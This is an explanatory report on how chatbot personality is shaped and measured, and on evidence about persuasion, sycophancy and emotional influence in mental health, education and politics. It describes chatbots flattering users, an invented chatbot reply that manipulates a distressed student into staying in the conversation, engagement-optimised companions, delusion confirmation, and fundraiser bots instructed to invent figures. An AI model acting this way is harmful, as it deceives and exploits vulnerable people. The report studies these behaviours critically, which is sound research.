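# Risks of persuasive and emotionally influential AI chatbots in mental health, education and political discussion

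## Chatbot personality, persuasion and manipulation: the basic ideas

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. People use chatbots to draft emails and fix code, but also to talk through a breakup, revise for an exam or make sense of a ballot. The companies that make chatbots have a lot of control over how chatty, flattering or confident they sound. Personality shaping means deliberately setting such traits through instructions, training or changes to the model's internal activity.

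A chatbot with a warm or confident manner can be more pleasant to use. It may also influence what people believe, feel and do more than a chatbot that gives the same information in a flat tone. That possibility matters most in mental health, education and political discussion.

### How a language model gets its manner

Developers first train a language model to predict how documents continue, using a huge collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads. This phase is called pre-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates what this task involves with a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model needs some working representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Predicting text well requires imitating the people in it well, and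 Marks and colleagues call these imitated characters personas.

A pre-trained model can act as a crude assistant without further training. The developer gives it a transcript of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", ending with the real user's request, and the model writes a plausible reply from the Assistant. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic did this by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant ahead of the real one.

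Post-training then sets the chatbot's manner more firmly. Developers run the model through many such dialogues and adjust its internal numbers to make the replies they prefer more likely and the ones they dislike less likely. If they prefer patient, warm replies, the chatbot becomes patient and warm. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the part of this work that shapes manner, which includes steps as simple as deleting stock phrases like "Certainly" from the training data. Lambert's slides show how a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and versions of it trained toward different personalities answer a user who wants to know where to buy steroids. All of them refuse. The original does so in one short sentence, the sarcastic version mentions Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the caring version gently suggests healthier approaches.

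A quicker method is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot before the user's first message. A sample in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* makes the model a math tutor for a 9th grader in an algebra class. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* offers ready-made prompts for businesses, including one that calls for a "cordial but transactional" relationship with the user and another that tells the model not to agree with claims that conflict with evidence. Lambert says that prompting gets "shockingly far" but breaks easily when a user pushes against it, whereas trained character tends to hold.

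Users also have some control over a chatbot's personality. In ChatGPT's settings, they can choose Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical instead of the default. OpenAI added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

OpenAI tells users that a personality changes only how ChatGPT communicates, not its abilities or safety rules, but the company's own examples suggest that the substance of an answer can change too. When asked whether one could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, the default personality answers "Technically… maybe" and the Candid one "not really". OpenAI's guide for businesses also says that personality instructions control "decision-making style" as well as tone. This overlap between style and substance would matter more in an answer about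 medication or a tax proposal, and it is one reason researchers have trouble testing style separately from content.

A chatbot's "personality" is a pattern in its language, such as a tendency to joke, agree, object or ask how the user is feeling. Researchers can score it with the Big Five, the standard five-trait model of human personality, but the score describes the chatbot's text and doesn't show whether the chatbot has an inner life. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* compares the Assistant with Hamlet, whose motives people can sensibly discuss although he isn't real. It leaves open what the system that generates the character may itself be.

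### Personality and personalization

Chatbot products often combine personality and personalization, but the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, separates them in *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems*. Personality is the chatbot's own character, which can be the same for every user. One of the think tank's examples is "Monday", a custom version of ChatGPT with the moody temper of someone who dreads the start of the week. Personalization is fitting messages to what the system has stored or inferred about one user. For example, an AI tutor might record which algebra topics a student has mastered and adjust its explanations to match, which it could do without a distinctive personality.

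The distinction between a chatbot's personality and its knowledge of the user matters for both evidence and remedies. If a chatbot that is both friendly and well informed about its user changes more minds than a plain one, researchers cannot tell from that result alone which feature caused the difference. Limits on how long a company keeps personal data would do little about a chatbot that flatters everyone equally. In practice, the two features reinforce each other. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that stored memories can give users the mistaken impression that the system understands and cares for them, and it expects future companion apps to build a whole personality from a new user's social media activity.

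### Persuasion, manipulation and related terms

Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, leave intent out of their definition of AI persuasion because a system may change users' beliefs in ways its designers never intended. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose task in 2022 was to check whether the language model LaMDA used discriminatory language, and who became convinced that it was sentient.

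Rational persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. A chatbot that sets out the costs and benefits of a bus lane, with figures the user can look up, persuades rationally even if it changes many minds. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting a weakness instead of offering reasons. Philosophers disagree about exactly where the boundary lies, but this working definition is enough to sort most cases. The size of an effect does not show which kind of influence produced it, because good arguments can shift opinion a lot and a lie may shift it only slightly.

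Emotional influence is an effect on a user's mood, trust, attachment or loneliness, whether or not any belief changes. It can be harmless or welcome. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas who was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. Emotional influence can also serve a company's interest in longer sessions. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that originated at Microsoft, whose designers explicitly optimized it for the number of turns per conversation. In the company's own study, its conversations averaged 23 turns, compared with nine for text conversations between people.

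Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Agreeing with a user who is right is therefore not sycophantic. Sycophancy is also different from warmth. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios, for *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025), that the two come from different behaviors in the model and that the company can train and test them independently. Experiments on deliberately warm chatbots can check this claim.

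Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort so much that going without it causes distress. Lambert recounts that when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so intensely that the company restored it for paying customers within about a day. Some of those users were probably dependent in this sense, but others may have just preferred the old product, and the protest alone isn't enough to tell the two groups apart.

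One reply can fall under several of these headings. In a hypothetical exchange, a first-year student named Maya writes to a chatbot at one in the morning, "I failed statistics. I think I should drop out, and my flatmates don't get it." The chatbot replies, "Trust your gut, you see this more clearly than they do. Most people who leave in their first year end up happier. Stay and talk a while, I'd hate for you to go." Maya answers that nobody else understands her.

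The opening sentence is sycophantic because it praises a judgment the chatbot has no basis for assessing. The claim about people who leave is persuasion if it moves Maya toward dropping out. It would be rational persuasion if it were true and Maya could check it, and manipulation if the chatbot had made it up. The plea to stay influences Maya emotionally, since it may well make her feel wanted. It is also manipulative, because it plays on loneliness to keep the conversation going. This exchange alone can't show whether Maya is emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Evidence for that would come weeks later, if she could no longer get through a bad evening without it.

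### How researchers measure influence

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for a charge on driving into the city center. They recruit 200 people and ask each to rate the idea from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favor). A computer then assigns 100 people at random to talk with a chatbot that argues for the charge. The other 100 have a control conversation of the same length with the same chatbot, but about baking bread. Afterwards everyone rates the charge again.

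Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, mood and everything else, so a final difference too large to be due to chance must come from the conversation. The control conversation accounts for the effects of spending ten minutes with any chatbot and of answering the same question twice. A test of personality needs a stricter comparison, in which one group talks to a warm chatbot and the other to a neutral one, and both chatbots make the same case with the same facts. This is hard to arrange, because if the warm version also writes longer replies or drops a caveat, the researchers can't tell whether warmth caused the difference.

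Now some invented numbers. In each group 60 people start at 20 and 40 people start at 70, which makes an average of 40. The control group stays there and the other group rises to 50. The effect is 10 points. How many people changed sides, meaning that they crossed the midpoint of 50? The average alone can't settle it:

- Everyone may have moved up by 10. The opponents are now at 30 and the supporters at 80, and nobody changed sides.
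- Twenty opponents may have jumped from 20 to 70 while everyone else stayed put. The average rises by the same 10 points, and 20% of the group changed sides.
- Ten opponents may have jumped from 20 to 70 while the other fifty edged up from 20 to 30. Here 10% did change sides, by coincidence.

Researchers often report such results in percentage points. They use the same unit for a difference between two shares, as when 40% of the control group and 44% of the treated group would vote for the charge. Only the second kind of result is based on counting people, so readers have to check which kind a headline figure is.

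The timing of the researchers' questions also matters. Burtell and Woodside, drawing on older work by the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues, note that someone can appear persuaded without any lasting change in behavior. A rating given a minute after the conversation measures something different from one given a month later.

The same design can measure effects on feelings. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The two-week group ended up less lonely than the one-day control group (a regression coefficient of −0.10, with p = 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time). The difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also met more people in person.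 Most participants (84.4%) used AI most often for productivity rather than company, and some said that during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. The experiment is therefore good evidence about AI use as a whole, but it doesn't show how much a chatbot's friendly manner contributes.

### Three sensitive settings, and how many people are in them

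A person who comes to a chatbot in distress may struggle to weigh its advice or end the conversation. Few conversations are of this kind. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages, while practical guidance, information and writing accounted for most of the rest. Axios cites a Washington Post analysis that put chats about emotions at around 10%. The two analyses use different units and categories, which could explain the gap. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users sent messages in a given week that suggested heightened emotional attachment to it, and that 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania. Even these small shares amount to hundreds of thousands of people, according to Axios.

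Counting people instead of messages gives very different results, especially among the young. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup study that surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. Of these, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers could not determine whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link. Surveys taken at one moment can rarely identify causes, which is why experiments like the one by Zhao and colleagues are useful.

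In education, the users are young and the chatbot acts as a teacher. Pupils can't easily check what it tells them, because they don't yet know the subject, and they are used to taking a teacher's word. NPR reports two American surveys from the fall of 2026. Common Sense Media, an online safety group, found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion, although most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 schoolchildren aged 9 to 17 and found that 90% had used a chatbot. Nearly two-thirds used one for schoolwork and also used one as a companion or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. Many children therefore use the same kind of product as a tutor and as a confidant, and if a chatbot explains fractions well, they may also trust its advice about friends.

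Bad advice about a breakup mostly harms the person who takes it, whereas bad advice about voting also affects other people, because a vote helps decide who governs them. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Americans who used chatbots to research their ballots, and even to choose candidates, before the November 2026 midterm elections. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults in late September, in which 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide whom to vote for (margin of error 2.9 percentage points). Labow fairly describes these users as few, but one adult in ten is far more than the margin in many close races, so even a modest average effect on such voters could matter if it ran consistently in one direction.

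## Giving a chatbot a chosen personality, and testing one on donors

A company can use a chatbot's manner to influence people only if it can choose that manner and reliably get it. The most detailed test of this is the preprint *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), from a team led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind. The team gave 18 language models the questionnaires that psychologists use on people, then tried to raise and lower their scores with short written descriptions. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in December 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The published abstract covers the same number of models and reaches the same main conclusions as the preprint. The detailed figures are from the preprint, which the team revised to add models from 2024.

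### A personality test for language models

In a Big Five questionnaire, people rate how well each of a list of short statements describes them, usually from 1 to 5. Their score on a trait is the average of their ratings for the statements about that trait. Some statements count in reverse, so agreeing with them lowers the score. Serapio-García and colleagues used two such questionnaires. The IPIP-NEO has 300 statements, 60 for each trait. The Big Five Inventory has 44, including "I see myself as someone who is talkative".

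Psychologists judge a questionnaire by comparing the answers of many people. A language model is only one respondent, so the researchers had each model answer as 1,250 invented ones. Every prompt combined one of 50 short self-descriptions, such as that of someone who works in an animal shelter and loves mushroom ravioli, with one of five lead-ins and one of five explanations of the rating scale. They put each statement in a separate prompt so that earlier answers couldn't affect later ones. The model's answer was the rating it gave the highest probability. Including 11 other scales for traits such as aggression and creativity, each model produced more than half a million answers.

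The researchers then checked the answers for reliability, which here means consistency. If a simulated person claims to be talkative, that person should also tend to claim to be outgoing. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single statements ÷ variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of statements. For example, a test might have two statements whose ratings each have a variance of 1 across all respondents. If the two ratings always rise and fall together, their total has a variance of 4, and alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/4) = 1. If the ratings are uncorrelated, their total has a variance of 2 and alpha is 0. Alpha is negative when the ratings tend to move in opposite directions. Serapio-García and colleagues required at least 0.70 on alpha and on two related measures.

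A consistent test can still measure the wrong thing, such as how much the respondent wants to please. Validity means that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. The researchers looked for three signs of it:

- A model's extraversion score on one questionnaire should go with its extraversion score on the other.
- That link should be clearly stronger than the link with the other four traits.
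- The scores should relate to other things as they do in people. For example, more agreeable respondents should report less aggression.

Post-training made most of the difference. The raw version of Meta's Llama 2 70B had alphas between −0.63 and 0.07, and its scores on the two questionnaires were unrelated. The chat version had alphas between 0.81 and 0.93, and its scores on the two correlated at about 0.8. Size also helped, with the largest Google model, Flan-PaLM 540B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o reaching 0.90, while the small Mistral 7B Instruct reached only 0.28.

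The variation came from the invented respondents, so a high score means that a model can play 1,250 people coherently, not that it has one personality of its own. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* likewise argues that such patterns depend on context and do not reflect a lasting disposition.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons*, go further and ask whether questionnaires developed for humans apply to language models at all. Serapio-García's own data give some reason to ask. In an exploratory analysis, the team checked whether the statements clustered into the five traits as they do in people. A little over 72% of the statements did for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but under 45% did for two of the other chat models.

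### Setting a trait at nine levels

For the second half of the study, the researchers needed a way to ask for more or less of a trait. They started with adjectives that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had linked to the Big Five and extended the list to 104. Most come in opposite pairs, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion. Adding qualifiers turns each pair into a nine-step scale. For kindness, part of agreeableness, the steps are extremely unkind, very unkind, unkind, a bit unkind, neither unkind nor kind, a bit kind, kind, very kind and extremely kind.

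Suppose someone wants a model with agreeableness at level 8. They tell it to respond in a way that fits a description like this one, which is slightly shorter than those in the study:

> I live on a farm. I drive a truck. I'm very trustful, very honest, very kind, very generous, very cooperative, very humble and very sympathetic.

For level 4, the prompt would include "a bit distrustful, a bit dishonest, a bit unkind" and so on. The method needs no training or access to the model's internals, so anyone who can write a system prompt can use it. Developers can also train a warm manner into a model or adjust its internal activity directly, and later experiments use both approaches.

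The researchers combined five traits, each at nine levels, with the 50 self-descriptions to make 2,250 prompts. They ran the prompts on twelve models and compared the trait level they had requested with the score they got. The average correlation was 0.80 or more in eleven of the models and about 0.75 in the other, the smallest Llama 2 chat model.

This was a rank correlation, which shows whether higher requested levels go with higher scores but not how much the scores change. Mistral 7B Instruct passed the 0.80 mark although its typical score rose by an average of only 0.78 points between the lowest and highest settings, out of a possible 4 points on the 1-to-5 scale. Flan-PaLM 540B came close to the maximum, with a mean shift of 3.67 points across the five traits. Its largest shift was 3.91 points, for extraversion, where the median rose from 1.07 to 4.98. GPT-4o's mean shift was about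 3.5 points.

Control was weaker when the researchers set all five traits at once, each extremely low or extremely high. The average shift fell to about 2.5 points for the two best models. This result probably matters more to product designers, who would want to specify more of a chatbot's personality than its warmth.

If a model is told that it is extremely talkative and then asked whether it is talkative, it could pass the test just by repeating its instructions. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García warns that a chatbot can score as very agreeable on a questionnaire and still turn aggressive when given the same prompts for a practical task.

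### From questionnaires to written posts

To see whether the chosen personality showed up outside the questionnaire, the team gave the same 2,250 descriptions to four of the models and asked for Facebook status updates on topics such as work, family and friends. They aimed for 225,000 updates from Flan-PaLM 540B and more than a million from each of the others. Apply Magic Sauce, a program built to estimate people's personality from their social media posts, then rated the text.

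The posts fit the prompts, sometimes crudely. One Flan-PaLM character with agreeableness set to its lowest level repeatedly wrote that it hated people. A character with very low conscientiousness wrote about waking from a four-hour nap to play video games, while a very conscientious one wrote about going camping and being unable to stop thinking about work. Across the four models, questionnaire scores correlated with the personality expressed in the posts at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 for people in earlier research.

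The comparison with people favors the models. Most people are near the middle on most traits, and they aren't given a list of adjectives before they post. The models received the same adjectives for both tasks, and the adjectives covered the full range of each trait. A wider spread raises a correlation even if the underlying link is no stronger. So the 0.67 correlation is good evidence that the effect of written instructions carries over from a questionnaire into ordinary writing, but weak evidence that models are more consistent than people.

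The adjectives for openness include "intelligent" and "socially progressive", so setting it to the lowest level means instructing the model to be extremely unintelligent and extremely socially conservative. Serapio-García and colleagues noticed that posts written at this setting expressed conservative political views, and suspected bias in the training data, but the prompt itself seems enough to explain them. Either way, an operator who adjusted openness this way to make a chatbot more or less imaginative would also change its politics.

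*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that such prompts also affect how well models do on tasks and how safely they behave. OpenAI's own examples of ChatGPT personalities show the same overlap between style and substance. Agreeableness includes "honest" and "moral", so a chatbot that followed the high-agreeableness prompt exactly would be kind but wouldn't flatter. This makes the setting a poor stand-in for sycophancy.

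### Whether a chosen personality lasts

The models in the study are old. The newest is a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and the Flan-PaLM models on which much of the analysis rests are older still. There is little reason to think that newer models follow such descriptions less well, since following instructions is what developers have trained them to do. How they behave without a personality prompt has also changed less than one might expect. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave the Big Five Inventory 20 times each to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5:

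| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

Even before anyone chooses a personality for them, these models score as more agreeable and much calmer than the average person in self-reports. Their scores barely varied between repetitions. The standard deviation for GPT-5's agreeableness was 0.18, compared with 0.72 among people.

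A chatbot that scores consistently on a repeated questionnaire may not keep the same manner over an evening's conversation. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that their writing task had only one turn, and their questionnaire deliberately presented each question without the earlier answers. In a real chat, the personality description at the top soon becomes a small part of a long document, and models use long inputs unevenly. This fits Lambert's remark that a prompted character breaks easily when a user pushes against it.

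Evidence on stability over time is less favorable than the headline results. *Personality testing of large language models* found only limited stability in models' scores when it repeated the tests later. This differs from drift within one conversation, but both suggest that a personality score measured under one set of conditions may not hold under others. A company may therefore not get the steady, friendly tutor it asked for, and a safety test that covers only the first reply may miss how the chatbot talks after two hours with someone who is upset.

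### The warning about persuasion and "AI psychosis"

The university publicized the study mainly as a warning. The announcement from St John's College, Cambridge opens by saying that chatbots can take on human traits "that make them more persuasive". It then warns of manipulation and "AI psychosis", and calls for urgent regulation. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) repeats the warning with the more careful "could make".

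Serapio-García and colleagues measured the models' text with questionnaires and a computer program. They did not measure persuasion, and no one read the models' posts as part of the experiment. The warning in the preprint's ethics section rests on other people's research. They cite work suggesting that a conversational agent is better at encouraging behavior when its personality fits the user's, and that personality matching makes real-life persuasion more effective. They infer that a tool for setting a chatbot's personality could also serve harmful ends.

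Matz and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of matching with a chatbot, reported in *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale*. They had ChatGPT write product advertisements, climate appeals and other messages to suit particular psychological profiles. Across seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, the matched messages had more influence than unmatched ones. Later experiments on political messages have found much weaker benefits from personalization.

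Even if the 2024 result held everywhere, it would only partly support the warning. Matz and colleagues fitted the message to the reader, whereas the Cambridge method sets the chatbot's own personality. Matching also requires personalization, because the chatbot has to know something about the user. Without that information, a chatbot that is equally cheerful with everyone will match only some of its users.

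Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues ran three experiments with 100 people each, reported in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*. In the last one, they measured each participant's personality and built two chatbots for that person, one with language that mirrored the participant's Big Five profile and one with language that fit the exact opposite. People felt more affiliation with chatbots that shared their traits, even though they knew they were talking to a machine. Liking a chatbot may well make people more open to its advice, but the experiment didn't measure what people did with any advice.

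The link to AI psychosis is even weaker, since the preprint's passage on persuasion doesn't mention it. AI psychosis is an informal term, not a diagnosis, for cases in which someone's delusions appear or grow worse during heavy chatbot use. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) addresses the problem directly and attributes it to models' tendency to agree with and flatter users who are already losing touch with reality. It tests eight models on 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, in which a simulated user becomes steadily more convinced of a delusion, such as having a messianic mission. Another model scores how far the chatbot confirms the delusion, helps with harmful plans or steps in to protect the user.

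That is a sensible test, and it is closer to the danger than a questionnaire is, but it too measures only what chatbots write, with no real patient. Neither study shows that turning up a trait such as agreeableness makes a delusion more likely. A better reason to take the Cambridge work seriously is that an auditor could use the team's published code and data to test whether a company's "neutral" tutor is neutral. Serapio-García argues that regulating chatbot personality has little point if nobody can measure it.

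### Eight fundraisers for an invented charity

To test whether a chatbot's personality sways people, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, recruited 360 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All lived in the EU or the UK and had given to charity before, and their average age was 45. Each spent three minutes with "Alex", a chatbot running on GPT-4o that collected donations for the Wildlife Protection Foundation, a charity the researchers had made up.

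There were eight versions of Alex. The team did not use the Big Five, and instead varied three features that earlier research had tied to persuasion and giving:

- **Attitude:** the optimistic Alex told success stories, while the pessimistic one dwelt on loss and death and never mentioned hope.
- **Authority:** the authoritative Alex spoke in confident statements about what "we" do, while the submissive one was hesitant and apologetic, asked questions and often said "I".
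- **Reasoning:** the rational Alex cited statistics and research, while the emotional one told personal stories full of grief or joy.

Each of the three features had two options, making eight combinations with 42 to 46 people in each. After the chat, participants received a virtual €10 and decided how much of it to give to the foundation. In a second task, they divided €10 between the foundation and a charity of their choice. Then they answered questions about their mood, the charity and how much they trusted Alex.

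Before the main experiment, the researchers checked whether people would notice the personalities. They had 193 other participants chat with one of the eight versions and identify its traits. An answer of "not sure" counted as wrong. Nearly 89% recognized its attitude and 74% its style of reasoning, but only 59% recognized its level of authority. When Alex was both optimistic and submissive, fewer than a quarter identified it as submissive. The researchers suggest that cheerfulness may come across as confidence.

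Serapio-García and colleagues could not have detected this sort of problem, because a program rated their models' posts. Users may find a chatbot bossy even when the company asked for a humble, upbeat one. The finding also affects how to interpret the donation results, because an experiment may not fairly test a feature that people don't notice.

The researchers registered in advance their predictions that optimistic, authoritative and emotional versions would raise more money, but none of the three held up. Average donations did not differ significantly between the eight versions (p = .07). Authority and reasoning made no detectable difference on their own. Attitude came closest to making a difference, but in the opposite direction from the prediction. People who talked to a pessimistic Alex tended to give more (p about .05), and the effect accounted for around 1% of the variation in donations.

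The effects on feelings were much clearer. People who had spoken with a pessimistic version felt worse, by 1.85 points in the researchers' model, and less in control. They also felt more negative about the cause. On average, they rated a pessimistic Alex 0.22 points lower for trust (p = .02) and 0.37 points lower for competence. A rational Alex seemed more competent than an emotional one. The trust result is less secure than the mood result, because trust did not differ significantly when the researchers compared all eight versions at once (p = .06).

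Three minutes of gloomy conversation can worsen someone's mood. For chatbots that talk with people in distress, this may matter more than the donations.

### Why the donation result is hard to interpret

Genç and colleagues see a possible danger in the combination of lower trust and higher giving. They suggest that a pessimistic chatbot may put people in a bad mood, which they then try to relieve by donating. They call this an "affective dark pattern", after the tricks that websites use to steer customers. If they are right, this would be a clear case of manipulation, because the decision to donate should rest on reasons, not on a bad mood the chatbot caused. It would also mean that asking users whether they trust a chatbot is a poor way to find out whether it influences them.

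The results don't establish this, because with a p-value of .05, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to about twice the observed difference. The researchers also tested three features, which raises the chance of at least one false positive from 5% to about 14%. They write in their discussion that participants exposed to pessimism "donated significantly more", which overstates their results, though elsewhere they call the effect marginal and ask readers to be cautious.

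The study also does not show that personality has no effect on giving. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect among the eight groups. The comparison between optimistic and pessimistic versions had about 180 people on each side. If the true difference were a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be small but worth a lot to a large charity, an experiment of this size would miss it slightly more than half the time. Comparisons between single versions, with about 45 people each, would miss a difference of that size even more often.

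The pattern is less clear in the second donation task. When people divided €10 between the foundation and their own charity, the pessimistic, submissive and emotional Alex got the largest share, but the pessimistic, authoritative and emotional Alex was one of the two that got the smallest. A simple effect of pessimism wouldn't explain this difference, though with groups this small it may just be noise. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment of their own in which an optimistic chatbot did better.

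The explanation based on bad moods has a further difficulty. Across all participants, people in a better mood gave more, by €0.52 for each point on the mood scale. People who trusted Alex more also gave more (€0.97 a point), as did those who found it more competent (€0.92 a point). If those links were causal, the loss of trust and competence alone should have cost the pessimistic versions about €0.55 per person:

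0.22 × €0.97 + 0.37 × €0.92 ≈ €0.55

Instead, they collected slightly more. Either some other effect of pessimism outweighed the loss, or the links are not causal. The second is quite plausible, because participants answered questions about trust and mood after deciding on their donation. Someone who has just given €8 has a motive to think well of the fundraiser. Genç and colleagues did not test whether mood explains the donations and offer the idea only as a possibility.

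In this experiment, a chatbot's "personality" also affected the information it gave. A chatbot that talks about dying animals tells donors something different from one that talks about rescued animals, and donors might reasonably conclude that the first charity needs the money more. If the information were true, it would be unfair to call this manipulation, because donors would be responding to the content of the appeal. But the instructions told all eight versions to make up realistic figures and stories, so every participant was dealing with a deceptive fundraiser, whatever its personality.

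The experiment also had no neutral version of Alex and no group that just read a leaflet. It can compare personalities with each other, but it can't show whether any of them raised donations above what people would have given anyway. Genç and colleagues mention an earlier study by Lisa Chalaguine and Anthony Hunter that did include such a comparison, and found a chatbot's arguments for COVID-19 vaccination more convincing than the same arguments on a web page.

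The €10 wasn't the participants' own money either. The researchers argue that this should affect the overall level of giving more than the differences between versions, which is reasonable but untested here. A better test of pessimism would use two chatbots that present the same true facts about a real charity, and would measure people's feelings before they decide what to give. It would need about 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation.

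## Chatbots trained to be warm, and the flattering ChatGPT update of 2025

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute trained five language models to sound warmer and then counted how many factual questions the models got wrong. They define warmth as how far a model's text leads users to infer good intentions, friendliness and trustworthiness. They tried to change only the models' manner, whereas the optimistic and pessimistic versions of Alex in the charity experiment differed in both their manner and what they told donors.

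### Rewriting 3,667 replies

The researchers started from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated. They removed obscene material and sampled equally from factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice, refusals and everything else. This left 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies.

GPT-4o then rewrote each reply as if it came from the user's closest and most supportive friend. The researchers instructed it to keep every fact, show empathy, reassure the user, validate their feelings, and write in a relaxed style using the word "we" (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, preprint). They compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals by hand.

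They fine-tuned Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o on these conversations, which means they trained the finished models a little further on a small set of examples. To check that the models had become warmer, they used a program that estimates whether a text is more likely to follow "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then leveled off, so the main comparison is between each original model and its version after two passes.

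The test used questions with known answers: 500 each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The researchers reworded the medical exam questions to sound as if a worried relative were asking them ("My brother, a 15-year-old..."). GPT-4o graded the answers leniently, passing any that were at least partly right. On a sample of 235 answers, it agreed with one human grader 90% of the time and with another 86%.

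### How much accuracy the models lost

Training models to be warm raised their error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest for trivia (4.9 points). The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test, so the average relative increase was about 60%.

The preprint includes some odd mistakes. When asked for the deadliest war in which the United States did not take part, the warm GPT-4o answered World War II and added that the United States had played a significant role in it. The warm Mistral Small treated Hitler's supposed escape to Argentina as an intriguing piece of history supported by declassified documents.

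The researchers then added a personal remark to each question. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the chatbot. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

The abstract gives a much larger range, of 10 to 30 points. It seems to describe the worst combinations of model and situation, because the preprint's breakdown by model runs from a quarter of a point to 27.5 points. These are some of its figures for the extra errors after warm training, in percentage points:

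| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |

The university's press release, by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), reported the top of the range as "up to 30% less accurate". GPT-4o, the strongest of the five models and the one behind ChatGPT at the time, lost far less accuracy than that. The effect of sadness also looks less general in the table than the average suggests. Sadness made the loss of accuracy from warm training much worse in three models, but in GPT-4o and Mistral Small the loss was smaller for sad users than for plain questions.

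To measure sycophancy, the researchers added a wrong answer to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' on these questions. But it was also 7.6 points higher when the user expressed no belief, according to the preprint, so only about 3.4 points of the 11-point gap reflect an extra tendency to give in to a mistaken user.

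### What the controls rule out

Retraining a model can damage it in ways that have nothing to do with tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations.

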